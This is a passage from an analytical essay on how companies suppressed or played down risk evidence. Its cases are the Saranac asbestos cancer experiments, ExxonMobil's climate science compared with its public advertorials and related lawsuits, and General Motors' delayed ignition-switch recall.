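| Lung tumour, with many tumour masses in the abdomen | 1 |
| Possible fibrosarcoma, a malignant tumour (Gardner added a question mark) | 1 |
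| Large lung mass of uncertain type | 1 |
| Several fairly large, adenoma-like nodules | 1 |
| One small adenoma, a benign tumour | 3 |
| Either a tumour or the result of an abscess | 1 |
| No tumour | 2 |

Gardner counted tumours in nine of the 11 mice (81.8%). Schepers wrote that this was six times the usual rate in the laboratory's mice. *The Saranac Coverup* puts it at sixteen times, but also gives a rate of about 19% for mice that breathed other dusts, which would make the asbestos rate only about four times as high.

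Chance alone would almost never produce nine tumours in 11 mice if the usual rate was 14% or even 19%. The comparison with the usual rate was weak, because Gardner ran no control group at the same time and the strain may have been unusually prone to cancer. Schepers claimed that most of the tumours were "truly malignant", but the notes describe only one or two that clearly were.

Gardner saw the problem and told Brown in February 1943 that a proper repeat would take two or three years and that the cancer question "would better be omitted from the present report". He then asked the National Cancer Institute for $10,000 to do the experiment with mice that rarely developed cancer. A committee turned him down in January 1944, objecting that the tumour rate meant little without genetic controls. The first omission therefore reflected Gardner's own judgement that the result was weak. He died in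 October 1946 without repeating the study.

Saranac also had evidence from human cases, which Schepers found when he visited in 1949 for the South African government. It was a file on 11 Quebec asbestos workers, nine with lung cancer and two with mesothelioma. Ivan Sabourin, the chief lawyer for the Quebec Asbestos Mining Association, told Schepers that he had brought the cases to Gardner in person between 1944 and 1946. Sabourin was collecting cases among retired workers because miners had begun to seek compensation for lung cancer. The doctors at two of the companies' clinics knew of only six cases among about 6,000 current workers and, by Schepers's account, were astonished to hear of the rest.

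### Removing the cancer findings

*The Saranac Coverup* reports that early in 1947 the sponsors agreed that publications would leave out "any objectionable material", which they defined as any relation between asbestos and cancer. A draft report of September 1948 nevertheless included a paragraph on tumours, and Brown sent it to the sponsors with his comments. Keasbey & Mattison (1948), one of the sponsors, replied that the report was confidential and was "the property of those who advanced the funds". The company called the tumour experiments inconclusive and wanted the paragraph deleted. It also wanted everything about human asbestosis moved to a separate, later report.

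"Inconclusive" was a fair description of Gardner's result in 11 mice, but a company that thought so could have published it with a warning about the missing controls, or paid for a better experiment. The sponsors instead tried to hide the edit. *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law* reports that they numbered the copies and asked for the drafts back; its authors obtained copy 27. According to The History of Asbestos Podcast, Brown thought it "unwise" to leave drafts in circulation in case the published version differed substantially.

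In 1951 Arthur Vorwald, Gardner's successor, and two colleagues published the asbestos experiments in a journal, calling their paper "a complete survey of the entire experimental investigation". Schepers found that they had copied Gardner's descriptions almost word for word but left out the mouse cancers. A June 1950 draft had mentioned white mice as animals whose lungs had not scarred. The published paper did include experiments showing that the dust scarred guinea pigs' lungs. The sponsors seem to have tolerated evidence of harm when it concerned asbestosis, which was already well known.

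The same year, Vorwald began the controlled experiment that Gardner had designed. He exposed 179 mice to chrysotile at about the recommended workplace limit and left 181 unexposed. After 14 months, 9.5% of the exposed mice and 5.5% of the others had tumours, a ratio of 1.7. By the time all the mice had died, the ratio had risen to 5.7. Schepers, who took over the laboratory from Vorwald, gave the figures to the Quebec sponsors and urged Vorwald to publish them, since his contract with the sponsors had ended. Vorwald never published them, and he served for almost three decades as an expert for the asbestos industry in lawsuits.

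This is the most serious part of the story because the experiment had a control group, which Gardner's lacked. But much of the behind-the-scenes account comes from Schepers, who was writing more than 40 years later and defending his predecessors' work. He also recalled that Brown had asked him to withdraw his university thesis, which mentioned the cancers, and had flown to South Africa to retrieve a copy. The epidemiologist Philip Enterline argued in 1993 that Gardner saw only benign tumours of a kind that mice get anyway. Schepers replied that Gardner was too experienced a pathologist to make that mistake. Nobody can check the diagnosis because the mouse slides disappeared from the laboratory's files after Schepers's first visit.

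The evidence about Lanza, the physician behind the Metropolitan Life study, is also mixed. Schepers credited him with insisting on the controlled mouse experiment. *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law* blames him for dismissing a New York University researcher in 1956 over the researcher's interest in industrial causes of cancer, particularly asbestos.

According to *The Saranac Coverup*, the Asbestos Textile Institute, a trade association, voted in 1957 against paying for cancer research because it would "stir up a hornet's nest". The members gave their reason, so this is a rare documented case of strategic ignorance, in which companies choose not to learn about a risk.

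### How the letters came out

In 1973 a federal appeals court ruled in *Borel v. Fibreboard* that a manufacturer must keep up with science as an expert would, test its product and disclose the dangers it could reasonably foresee. Under that rule a plaintiff could win by showing that a company should have known about asbestosis, and could argue this from old medical journals alone. Simpson's letters were evidence that executives at two companies did know. The History of Asbestos Podcast's *The Less Said About Asbestos, the Better* says the October 1935 letter lay in a vault for 42 years, which would mean it came out in 1977. Newspapers were reporting on the correspondence by November 1978.

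Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 and emerged in 1988, leaving a trust to pay claimants. The Simpson letters probably hurt the company in front of juries, but they can't explain the bankruptcy on their own. More than half of the 25 largest US asbestos manufacturers had declared bankruptcy by the early 1990s, and most of them had no part in that correspondence. Asbestos had made a great many people ill, and some 700,000 people eventually brought claims.

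### Was the danger already public?

In *The silence*, Lilienfeld (1991) concluded that the asbestos industry and many of its insurers had systematically developed and then suppressed information about asbestos and cancer. Lilienfeld argued that because this delayed warnings, millions of workers were exposed and hundreds of thousands died. *MetLife and its corporate allies* (2013) similarly claims that the public learned of the hazards of asbestos and silica long after the industry did.

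One objection is that anyone with access to a medical library could have learned most of this. Castleman counted at least 60 publications on asbestosis by 1932. One of them, a 1930 British survey of 363 workers, found the disease in 26% of them and in 80% of those with 20 or more years in the industry. Schachtman Law's *Selikoff Timeline & Asbestos Litigation History (Revised)* notes that the physician Alice Hamilton wrote about the risks of asbestos in an American trade union journal in 1936. Castleman also counted more than 80 articles and abstracts on asbestos and cancer by 1950, and a 1944 editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* listed asbestos among known and suspected causes of occupational cancer.

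Even the mouse result was not new. *Asbestosis and Cancer of the Lung* (1949) reported that the German researchers Nordmann and Sorge had exposed mice to asbestos dust, and that 20% of the survivors developed a different type of lung cancer from the one mice get spontaneously. Germany made lung cancer with asbestosis a compensable disease in 1943, according to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*.

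*Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law* answers that regulators never had a legitimate scientific debate to wait on, because the companies had manipulated the literature. On this view, the number of articles matters little, since readers could not tell which ones sponsors had edited. This argument fits the 1951 paper well, which gave scientists the impression that America's leading dust laboratory had studied asbestos thoroughly and had no cancer to report. But it doesn't explain why the many articles that did report cancer had so little effect.

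Later events suggest that publication alone would not have brought quick regulation. In 1955 the British epidemiologist Richard Doll reported 11 lung cancer deaths among long-serving asbestos workers, against 0.8 expected. *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia* (Selikoff, Churg and Hammond, 1964) reported 45 deaths from cancer of the lung or pleura (the lining of the lungs) among 632 American insulation workers, against 6.6 expected. Before 1971 the US government limited asbestos dust only in special cases, such as work on some federal contracts, and did not enforce those limits. Since human deaths on this scale took years to lead to a general rule, results from 11 mice would probably not have led to one in 1943. Lilienfeld's death toll therefore looks too high as an estimate of the deaths caused by hiding the cancer research, though silence about asbestosis may have caused more.

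Besides regulation, workers' knowledge of the risk was at stake. Workers who installed insulation did not read pathology journals, but a warning from the manufacturer could have reached them. Suppression most plausibly made a difference with the Quebec cases, because no outside scientist could have supplied them. When about 5,000 asbestos miners in the province went on strike in February 1949, partly to demand dust control, the 11 cases were in a file at Saranac.

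## Exxon: published climate science and contrary public statements

Exxon published climate research from the early 1980s, unlike the asbestos companies, which had hidden research done at Saranac. Most of its scientists' papers that took a position on global warming accepted that people were causing it. But Exxon, Mobil (which merged with it in 1999) and the merged company, ExxonMobil, spent years arguing in public, including in newspapers, that the science was too uncertain to justify strong action. ExxonMobil denies that it suppressed research, and in 2019 it defeated New York State in a securities case about climate costs.

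### The carbon dioxide programme

In July 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, briefed the company's Management Committee on the greenhouse effect. One of his graphs, borrowed from an outside climate scientist, showed carbon dioxide making the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. In a 1979 internal study, Exxon staff wrote that according to the most widely held theory, the trend in fossil fuel use would cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". They added that the climate models were very uncertain.

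Exxon's research arm ran three large climate projects from about 1979 to 1982, and for one, it fitted an oil tanker with instruments to measure carbon dioxide in the air and the sea. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, traced the company's motives through its internal papers. A 1978 memo requesting a "credible scientific team" promised "great public relations value". A 1980 plan gave the business reason, which was that future decisions to control carbon dioxide "could impose limits on fossil fuel combustion". ExxonMobil said in 2015 that two of the three projects had nothing to do with carbon dioxide emissions, but Supran and Oreskes found internal documents that contradict this.

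In 1982 Exxon staff wrote a primer on the greenhouse effect, which the company circulated widely among managers and marked as proprietary. Their best estimate was that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 1.3 to 3.1°C. They warned of "potentially catastrophic events", such as the melting of an Antarctic ice sheet, which could raise sea level by about 5 metres and flood Florida and Washington, D.C. But they wrote that there was not yet unambiguous evidence of warming, that nobody was likely to detect it before 1995, and that large changes in energy use would be premature.

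Exxon dropped the large projects in the early 1980s amid budget cuts. The evidence that this was strategic ignorance is weak, because the company kept up a cheaper programme of climate modelling with university partners and published the results. In 1984 it said one aim of this work was to "establish a scientific presence". Much of the later output came from one scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, who joined in 1986 and co-wrote 52 of the 72 peer-reviewed publications that Supran and Oreskes collected.

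### Testing the company's forecasts

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, compared the company's forecasts with what happened. They searched the 72 publications and 32 internal documents for forecasts that gave temperatures over time and the corresponding carbon dioxide levels. Seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five peer-reviewed papers from 1985 to 2003 qualified. These 12 documents contained 16 projections, counting high, middle and low scenarios separately. Company scientists built or ran the models for 12 of the projections, usually with academics, and took the other four from outside research.

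The researchers converted the graphs to numbers and compared each projection with observed temperatures from its publication until 2019, or until the projection ended. They first compared the warming per decade. However, a model can be right about the climate and wrong about how much fuel people will burn, so they also compared the warming for a given amount of extra trapped heat, which climate scientists call radiative forcing. They scaled this to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

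implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Where a document gave only carbon dioxide levels, they calculated ΔF as 5.35 × ln(C₁/C₀), with C₀ the starting concentration and C₁ the later one. For example, a hypothetical rise from 340 to 410 parts per million gives a ΔF of about 1, so a model that projected 0.5°C of warming would imply about 1.9°C for a doubling.

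A projection counted as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projection and observation included zero. The share of accurate projections depended on the measure and on whether each scenario was counted separately.

| What they counted | Accurate on warming per decade | Accurate on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 projections | 10 (63%) | 12 (75%) |
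| 12 sets of projections, one for each graph or table | 10 (83%) | 9 (75%) |

Exxon's projections of warming averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, compared with 0.19 ± 0.03°C for 18 academic and government projections published between 1970 and 2007.

A forecast with a wide enough confidence interval will include almost any outcome, so the researchers also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one only as accurate as the no-warming forecast scores zero. If the world warmed by 0.20°C per decade, for example, a forecast of a steady 0.25°C per decade would score about 75%.

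The 16 projections averaged 67% on both warming per decade and warming per unit of forcing. The company's own models averaged 72% on the first measure and 75% on the second. The independent projections averaged 69%. The 1982 primer's projection scored 82% on warming per decade but narrowly failed the accuracy test, partly because the primer gave no error range for it. The best projection, from a 1985 paper, scored 99%. The oldest, from 1977, overestimated the warming and did worse than a projection of no warming on the forcing measure.

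The study is strong evidence that Exxon's scientists understood the problem about as well as anyone. It is weaker evidence of concealment, because it suggests that academic and government scientists knew about as much as Exxon did. Exxon's memos contained nothing like the Quebec cancer cases, which outsiders could not have supplied. Managers in 1982 could not know that the forecasts would prove accurate, but they did know that their own scientists' estimates ruled out zero warming.

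### Papers against advertisements

In 2017, Supran and Oreskes compared what the companies told different audiences. They collected 187 documents, including 36 advertorials (paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles) from the *New York Times*. They read each document's abstract, introduction and conclusion closely and the rest as needed, and recorded whether the writers acknowledged or doubted that global warming was real and caused by people, that it was serious, and that it was solvable.

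They did not count doubts about whether warming was real in documents up to 1990, or doubts about whether people caused it in documents up to 1995, because doubt can be reasonable when a science is young. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, concluded in 1990 that warming was real and in 1995 that people caused it. One author coded every document, and both independently coded a random sample of 36. Their overall ratings on whether warming was real and human-caused matched 89% of the time.

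| Type of document | Number | Took a position on human-caused warming | Share of those that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications, such as speeches and reports | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the advertorials that took a position, 81% expressed only doubt. The companies also claimed in 64% of all the advertorials, compared with 3% of the peer-reviewed publications, that warming would be too hard or too costly to tackle.

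The share of internal documents counted as acknowledging human-caused warming depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without that allowance, only 17% acknowledged the warming without expressing doubt, and 61% mixed acknowledgement with doubt. So Exxon's managers read that warming was likely but its size uncertain. Years later, when the science was firmer, the public read mostly about the uncertainty.

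The peer-reviewed publications also had a much smaller potential audience than the advertorials. Half of the publications had 21 citations or fewer, from which Supran and Oreskes inferred an average readership of tens to hundreds. Supran and Oreskes needed the libraries of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and loans from abroad, to find all the publications. Millions of people could see the advertorials, which Mobil and then ExxonMobil ran every Thursday from 1972 to 2001, though only a few of the advertorials dealt with climate.

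### How the companies played down the risk

In a 1988 internal memo, an Exxon employee proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In a 1997 advertorial, shortly before governments met in Kyoto to agree on emission cuts, Mobil wrote, "We still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play". In 2000 Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive, wrote that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming.

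Company scientists had been much more definite. In 11 documents from 1979 to 1985, they estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable, and the middle estimate was 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 the IPCC announced that it had detected a human influence on the climate. Kheshgi contributed to that report and helped write the summary of the IPCC's 2001 report, which attributed most of the warming of the previous 50 years to people. In 2002 Raymond said ExxonMobil did not believe science had demonstrated the link between fossil fuels and warming.

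Some later statements described the science more fairly. Rex Tillerson, Raymond's successor, said in 2012 that carbon dioxide would "have a warming impact" and disputed only how large it would be. But in 2015 he said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. In the 1982 primer's graph, the difference in warming was 1.3°C.

ExxonMobil also presented evidence selectively. Its 2000 advertorial "Unsettled Science" included a graph of past sea temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the North Atlantic, to suggest that natural variation was large. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist whose data the graph used, called this "very misleading" because one patch of ocean does not represent the planet.

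The advertorials also never mentioned that limits on warming could leave oil, gas or coal in the ground, a risk to the companies' own business that 24 of the other documents discussed. Company researchers calculated how much carbon the world could still emit from 2015 to 2100 while limiting warming to 2°C or carbon dioxide to 550 parts per million. Their range of 251 to 716 billion tonnes overlaps with later estimates of 442 to 651 billion.

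After 2004, ExxonMobil's public emphasis moved from doubt to "risk". Supran and Oreskes found that 14 of the 15 advertorials from 2005 onwards that acknowledged human-caused warming did so only implicitly, usually by discussing energy efficiency or new technology. In a later paper, *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2021), they used software to compare the vocabulary of 180 documents and found that the company had publicly overused some terms, such as climate "risk" and consumers' "demand" for energy, and avoided others.

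ExxonMobil also funded people and groups that expressed doubts about climate science. It helped fund a 2005 article that questioned whether carbon dioxide was the main cause of Arctic warming, and a 2007 article that called alarm about polar bears premature. The National Black Chamber of Commerce, which it funded, still claimed in 2020 that no sound science supported global warming. Funding a group does not show that the company chose its words, and business associations have many other aims. But Mobil knew that such arguments were weak. A 1995 primer it co-wrote for the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobbying group, rejected the sceptics' case as unconvincing.

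### ExxonMobil's replies

ExxonMobil "unequivocally" rejected the allegation that it had suppressed climate research. It published some of its internal documents and a list of more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists, told critics to read them all, and accused journalists of picking out damaging sentences. Supran and Oreskes accepted part of this defence, concluding that the company had contributed to climate science and that its internal documents reflected the scientific knowledge of the time, but that its advertorials had misled the public.

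Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, criticised the study's method in *Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020). According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, Swarup objected that the study had used Mobil's advertorials to show that Exxon was inconsistent, although the two were separate companies until 1999. He also complained that the study covered a tiny share of Mobil's advertorials, "cherry-picked" by the campaign group Greenpeace, and cited a review that questioned the study's coding of the documents.

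The complaint about separate companies was partly justified. Most of the early internal papers came from Exxon and the advertorials of the 1990s came from Mobil, so the differences between them did not by themselves show that either company had contradicted its own scientists. In *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020), Supran and Oreskes cited a 1983 Mobil report whose writers had warned that a doubling of carbon dioxide might warm the planet by 1.7 to 3.3°C and lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. They added that ExxonMobil had hired the reviewer, Kimberly Neuendorf of Cleveland State University, to help defend it in lawsuits, and that no journal had published her review. The advertorials published after the merger are even stronger evidence, because ExxonMobil employed Kheshgi when it ran "Unsettled Science".

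*Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020) reports a search of newspaper archives and a check of 1,448 advertisements, done in response to the complaint about the sample. From 1989 to 2004, the period of the original study, 39 advertorials took a position on human-caused warming, and 72% of them expressed only doubt. That was lower than the 81% in the smaller sample, but it did not change the conclusion. Over the whole period from 1972 to 2009, the share was 51%.

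ExxonMobil has also pointed out that Rockefeller charities paid for some of the academic and journalistic work against it, and Supran and Oreskes have given expert help in some of the lawsuits. These are reasons to check Supran and Oreskes's coding, and readers can do so because the two published the quotations it is based on.

### Why publishing was not enough

The list of papers rebuts a charge of outright suppression, but not one of soft suppression. Suppose the solvent maker from the earlier examples published its rat study in a toxicology journal, then ran monthly newspaper ads saying that nobody knew whether solvents affect the liver. Toxicologists would learn of the danger, but most people using the solvent would not.

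Exxon's published research may have made its public statements more persuasive. A 1982 Exxon letter said the research gave the company "the credentials required to speak with authority", and the company later cited those credentials to government officials. An AI developer could publish a frank system card (a document describing a model's tests and known risks) while its executives dismissed the same risks in interviews.

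Nobody has measured how much the advertorials delayed climate policy. Supran and Oreskes cited an experiment in which reading a real ExxonMobil advertorial substantially changed how important readers considered an issue, which is different from changing their view of the science. Governments could also read the IPCC's reports, and many other companies lobbied against emission cuts.

### The lawsuits

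Fortune's *Exxon Climate Claims Called Potentially 'False and Misleading'* (2017) reported that New York's attorney general was examining how ExxonMobil had estimated the cost of climate change for investors. The state then sued, alleging that the company had told investors it used one set of future carbon costs in its planning while often using lower ones. ExxonMobil's lawyer called the claims "false, twisted and not connected to reality", according to Legal Newsline. In December 2019, after a trial without a jury, Justice Barry Ostrager ruled that the state had not proved that the company made any material misstatement that would have misled a reasonable investor. He stressed that he was deciding a securities fraud case, not a climate change case, so his ruling did not settle whether ExxonMobil's advertorials misled the public.

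Massachusetts sued in October 2019, alleging that ExxonMobil had deceived investors and consumers. The company called the complaint baseless and politically motivated. The case was still in discovery in April 2026, when the state disclosed new internal documents while opposing ExxonMobil's request to limit what it had to hand over. *New Documents Expose Exxon's Attempt to Suppress Damning Climate Evidence*, an opinion article by Regunberg (2026), described testimony by Joseph Weissman, a scientist in ExxonMobil's former algae fuel programme. Asked about a press release that presented the fuel as a climate solution, Weissman called its claims "patently false" and said he had told the company so. No court has ruled on this evidence.

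Many of the other lawsuits depend on a case that the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, brought against ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor over the local costs of climate change. The companies asked the U.S. Supreme Court to block it, arguing that federal law rules out such claims under state law. The Court heard arguments on October 5, 2026, and no decision had been reported as of early December. Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, reported that the ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, thought the outcome was uncertain. If the companies win, many of these claims could end before a jury hears what the companies knew and told the public. The Massachusetts case may be less at risk because it concerns what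 ExxonMobil told its customers and investors more than the damage its emissions caused.

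## The General Motors ignition switch: knowledge scattered across the company

For about ten years, engineers, lawyers and crash investigators at General Motors (GM) each knew only some of the facts about a dangerous ignition switch, whereas Exxon's managers could read what their own scientists had concluded about the climate. The switch could turn off a moving car and disable its airbags. GM began selling cars with it in 2002 and recalled them in 2014. Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to explain the delay, found no deliberate cover-up. A year later, GM admitted in a criminal case that it had failed to disclose the defect to its regulator and the public.

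### How the key could slip

The ignition had a Run position for driving, an Accessory position that powered only a few systems, and an Off position. A spring-loaded plunger inside the switch was supposed to hold the key in Run. GM's specification called for a torque (twisting force) of 20 newton-centimetres to move the key to Accessory, with a minimum of 15. In February 2002 an engineer at Delphi, the supplier, reported a reading as low as 9.5, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. With a weight hanging 5 centimetres from the centre of the key, it would take about 300 grams to produce 15 newton-centimetres and less than 200 grams to produce 9.5.

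A driver's knee or a heavy bunch of keys could therefore turn the key. The key ring hung in a wide slot, so it could slide to one side and exert more leverage than it would have in a round hole. When the key slipped, the engine stopped and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The airbag control module also lost power, so the fault made a crash both more likely and more dangerous.

Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge of the switch, approved it anyway. Delphi had warned that a fix could crack other parts or wear the switch out early, and he did not want to harm its electrical performance or delay production. In one email he called himself "tired of the switch from hell". Fortune (2014) reported that, according to Valukas, DeGiorgio told nobody the switch was substandard. GM put it in the Saturn Ion, then in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars.

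### Ten years of partial knowledge

Customers and GM's own test drivers soon reported that the cars stalled. GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries in November 2004. Valukas (2014) recounted in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* that engineers took their proposals to a committee that included specialists in different vehicle systems, so that someone would notice if a problem in one system affected another. Nobody on the inquiry realised that the airbags would fail. In March 2005 the engineers offered the committee two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch, and GM closed the inquiry without changing anything. It also rejected an improvement to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

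The engineers regarded the stalls as a matter of "customer convenience", according to the ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?*. Staff heard both that "when safety is at issue, cost is irrelevant" and that "cost is everything", according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). Because the engineers did not treat the stalls as a safety issue, they could reject a fix for having no "acceptable business case".

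The classification would have been doubtful even if the airbags had worked. The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance thought that a sudden loss of power steering and brakes was a potential safety problem and that GM should fix it whatever the cost, but his colleagues disagreed. In March 2010 GM recalled Cobalts for an unrelated steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was a safety defect by itself, but it did not apply the same reasoning to the switch.

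The airbag connection took much longer to emerge, although some GM employees had understood by 2001 that the airbag module would shut down if the key moved out of the Run position.

| When | What someone knew | Why it didn't settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | DeGiorgio knew that the switch failed the specification. | By Valukas's account, he told nobody. |
| 2004–2005 | Engineers knew that the key could slip and stall the car. | They did not connect this with the airbags. |
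| 2006 | DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch for new cars. | He kept the old part number, so nobody could tell the two switches apart without opening them. |
| 2007 | A Wisconsin police officer and an Indiana University team blamed the key's position for the airbag failure in a fatal Cobalt crash. | GM had the officer's report on file, but no engineer investigating the switches reported seeing it until 2014. |
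| 2011 | Lawyers and engineers knew that airbags had failed in several Cobalts with the key out of Run. | They had not traced this to the switch's low torque. |

The unchanged part number was especially harmful because it hid the change to the switch from investigators. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) describes how John Sprague, an engineer who worked with GM's liability lawyers, began tracking Cobalt airbag failures in 2007. The failures seemed to stop with the 2008 model year, but GM's records showed the same switch in every car, so investigators looked for other causes. GM normally required a new part number for such a change. Other engineers knew about the change, and one inquiry had recorded it in March 2007, but the people studying the crashes did not see that record. DeGiorgio has since said that he did his job and did not lie.

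GM's regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also missed the connection. It reviewed data on Cobalt airbag failures in 2007 and 2010, and each time decided that it lacked the data for a formal investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014), from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which investigated the recall, reports that committee staff found the agency had missed several opportunities of its own.

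### The outside engineer who compared the switches

GM assigned a safety investigator to the airbag failures in August 2011. In March 2012, engineers visiting a scrapyard noticed that a Cobalt's key turned very easily. They bought fishing scales from a bait shop to measure the force needed to turn it, and one of them then found the old complaints about the switch. In May, a second visit with better equipment confirmed that most cars from model years 2003 to 2007 fell below the specification for that force. The investigators had a probable cause, but they still did not know why later cars were fine. DeGiorgio had told them he knew of no relevant change.

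A lawsuit revealed that the switch had been changed. Brooke Melton, 29, died in Georgia in March 2010 when her 2005 Cobalt crashed, and her family's lawyer argued that the switch had cut the power steering. An engineer working for the family took apart an original switch and a later one and found that the later one had a longer plunger. When the lawyer showed DeGiorgio X-ray photographs of the two switches on April 29, 2013, DeGiorgio again denied under oath that he knew of a change. The next day he took two switches apart himself and saw the difference. By his account, he told two supervisors, who advised him to let the legal department handle it.

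GM then hired its own expert to study the switches, and its safety investigator understood that he should pause his work until the expert had finished. In June a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his 2007 Cobalt hit trees and the driver's airbag did not open. In July the expert confirmed what the family's engineer had found. Valukas told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014) that GM staff understood the change only because of the comparison in the lawsuit. Nobody at GM had made that comparison in more than five years of investigating the airbag failures, although it required no special equipment.

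### What the lawyers knew

GM's lawyers saw the crashes as individual claims, but by early 2011 some had noticed a pattern. One case concerned a 25-year-old nursing student in Tennessee who died when her Cobalt's airbags failed. A GM engineer explained to the legal staff that the airbag module shuts down when the switch is off. GM, which faced possible punitive damages, settled three months later.

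In July 2011 several lawyers took the unusual step of calling a meeting with the safety investigators, where an engineer showed photographs of three of the worst crashes. By March 2012 the investigator had made little progress, so the lawyer in charge of airbag claims called another meeting. In May the lawyer who advised on recalls asked a vice president to be an "Executive Champion" for the matter. According to the ABA Journal, the first champion thought the job was to remove obstacles and find resources. The role later passed to another executive.

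After that the lawyers mostly waited for the engineers. In July 2012 a newly hired lawyer asked why GM had not recalled the Cobalt. Colleagues said the engineers had not yet found a solution, and the lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could. In July 2013 the outside lawyers in the Melton case urged GM to settle, warning that the family could argue convincingly that GM had done "essentially" nothing about the defect for nine years. GM paid $5 million the next month, ending the family's claim before a jury could hear that argument, but left the switches in the cars.

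GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, and its general counsel, Michael Millikin, said they had not known about the problem. Valukas accepted this, and Insurance Journal (2014) reported his finding that top officials knew few details about the switches. A JD Supra commentary on the Valukas report noted that the company's attorneys never notified senior management of the problem. ACC Docket's *A Failure to Start*, written for in-house lawyers, offers as a reason that junior lawyers tend to follow the normal chain of command, rather than go over their superiors' heads, unless they are almost certain there is a problem.

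This explains why Millikin might not have heard about the defect, but other fairly senior people did. A vice president chaired the May 2012 meeting at which an engineer blamed the switch, and the company's safety director attended.

### Nods, salutes and words to avoid

Valukas traced much of the delay to ordinary habits. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes his account of the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan that nobody means to carry out. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that someone else was responsible. Valukas also found that the switch had passed through an "astonishing number of committees", and he could not identify who had made the decisions.

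Committees can fail to act on a warning even if most of their members are conscientious. Under GM's policy, a suspected defect went through an investigation, a weekly review, a team that gathered information, a committee that recommended action and a committee of three vice presidents that decided. If each of these five stages advanced a real defect 80% of the time (an invented figure), only about a third of real defects would lead to a recall, though everyone involved could reasonably believe that they usually did the right thing.

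A number of employees told Valukas that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. This belief was harmful whether or not a lawyer had ever said so, because without notes, neither colleagues who joined an inquiry later nor plaintiffs could learn what had been discussed.

When the regulator announced GM's penalty, it also criticised training materials that explicitly discouraged employees from writing words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety related" (NHTSA, 2014). Companies give such advice because they fear legal discovery, the same worry that prompted the lawyer's warning to Brown & Williamson in 1970. Courts have since had to consider lawyers' advice on how Meta's staff wrote up research. But GM was legally required to report safety-related defects, so its training discouraged engineers from using the words that would have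 shown that the duty applied.

GM's omission of the word "stall" from a dealer bulletin is a clearer example of concealment. In February 2005 GM sent dealers an accurate notice that the key could slip and stall the car. Later that year it replaced the notice with a formal bulletin that left the word out. A senior manager in the group that investigated safety problems ordered the omission to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, knowing that customers would describe the problem as stalling. A dealer who searched for "stall" would not find the bulletin. About 430 customers received the key insert that the bulletin recommended. This was soft suppression, because GM released the information in a form that made it hard to find.

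### The recall and the penalties

GM's committee of vice presidents voted for a recall on January 31, 2014. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), an agreement between the regulator and GM, describes how the recall grew.

| Date GM notified NHTSA | Cars added | Which cars |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | 619,122 | Cobalts and Pontiac G5s |
| February 25 | 748,024 | Ions and three other models |
| March 28 | 823,788 | Later cars that might have received a faulty switch during repairs |
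| Total in the United States | 2,190,934 | |

The last group was probably large because the old and new switches shared a part number.

GM acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have stopped the front airbags from opening. GM's compensation fund, run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, accepted claims for 124 deaths. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) also reports 275 serious injuries.

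In the consent order, GM admitted that it had failed to report the defect within five working days, as the law required. It paid $35 million, the most NHTSA could then fine a company for a related series of violations, plus $7,000 for each day it was late in fully answering the regulator's questions.

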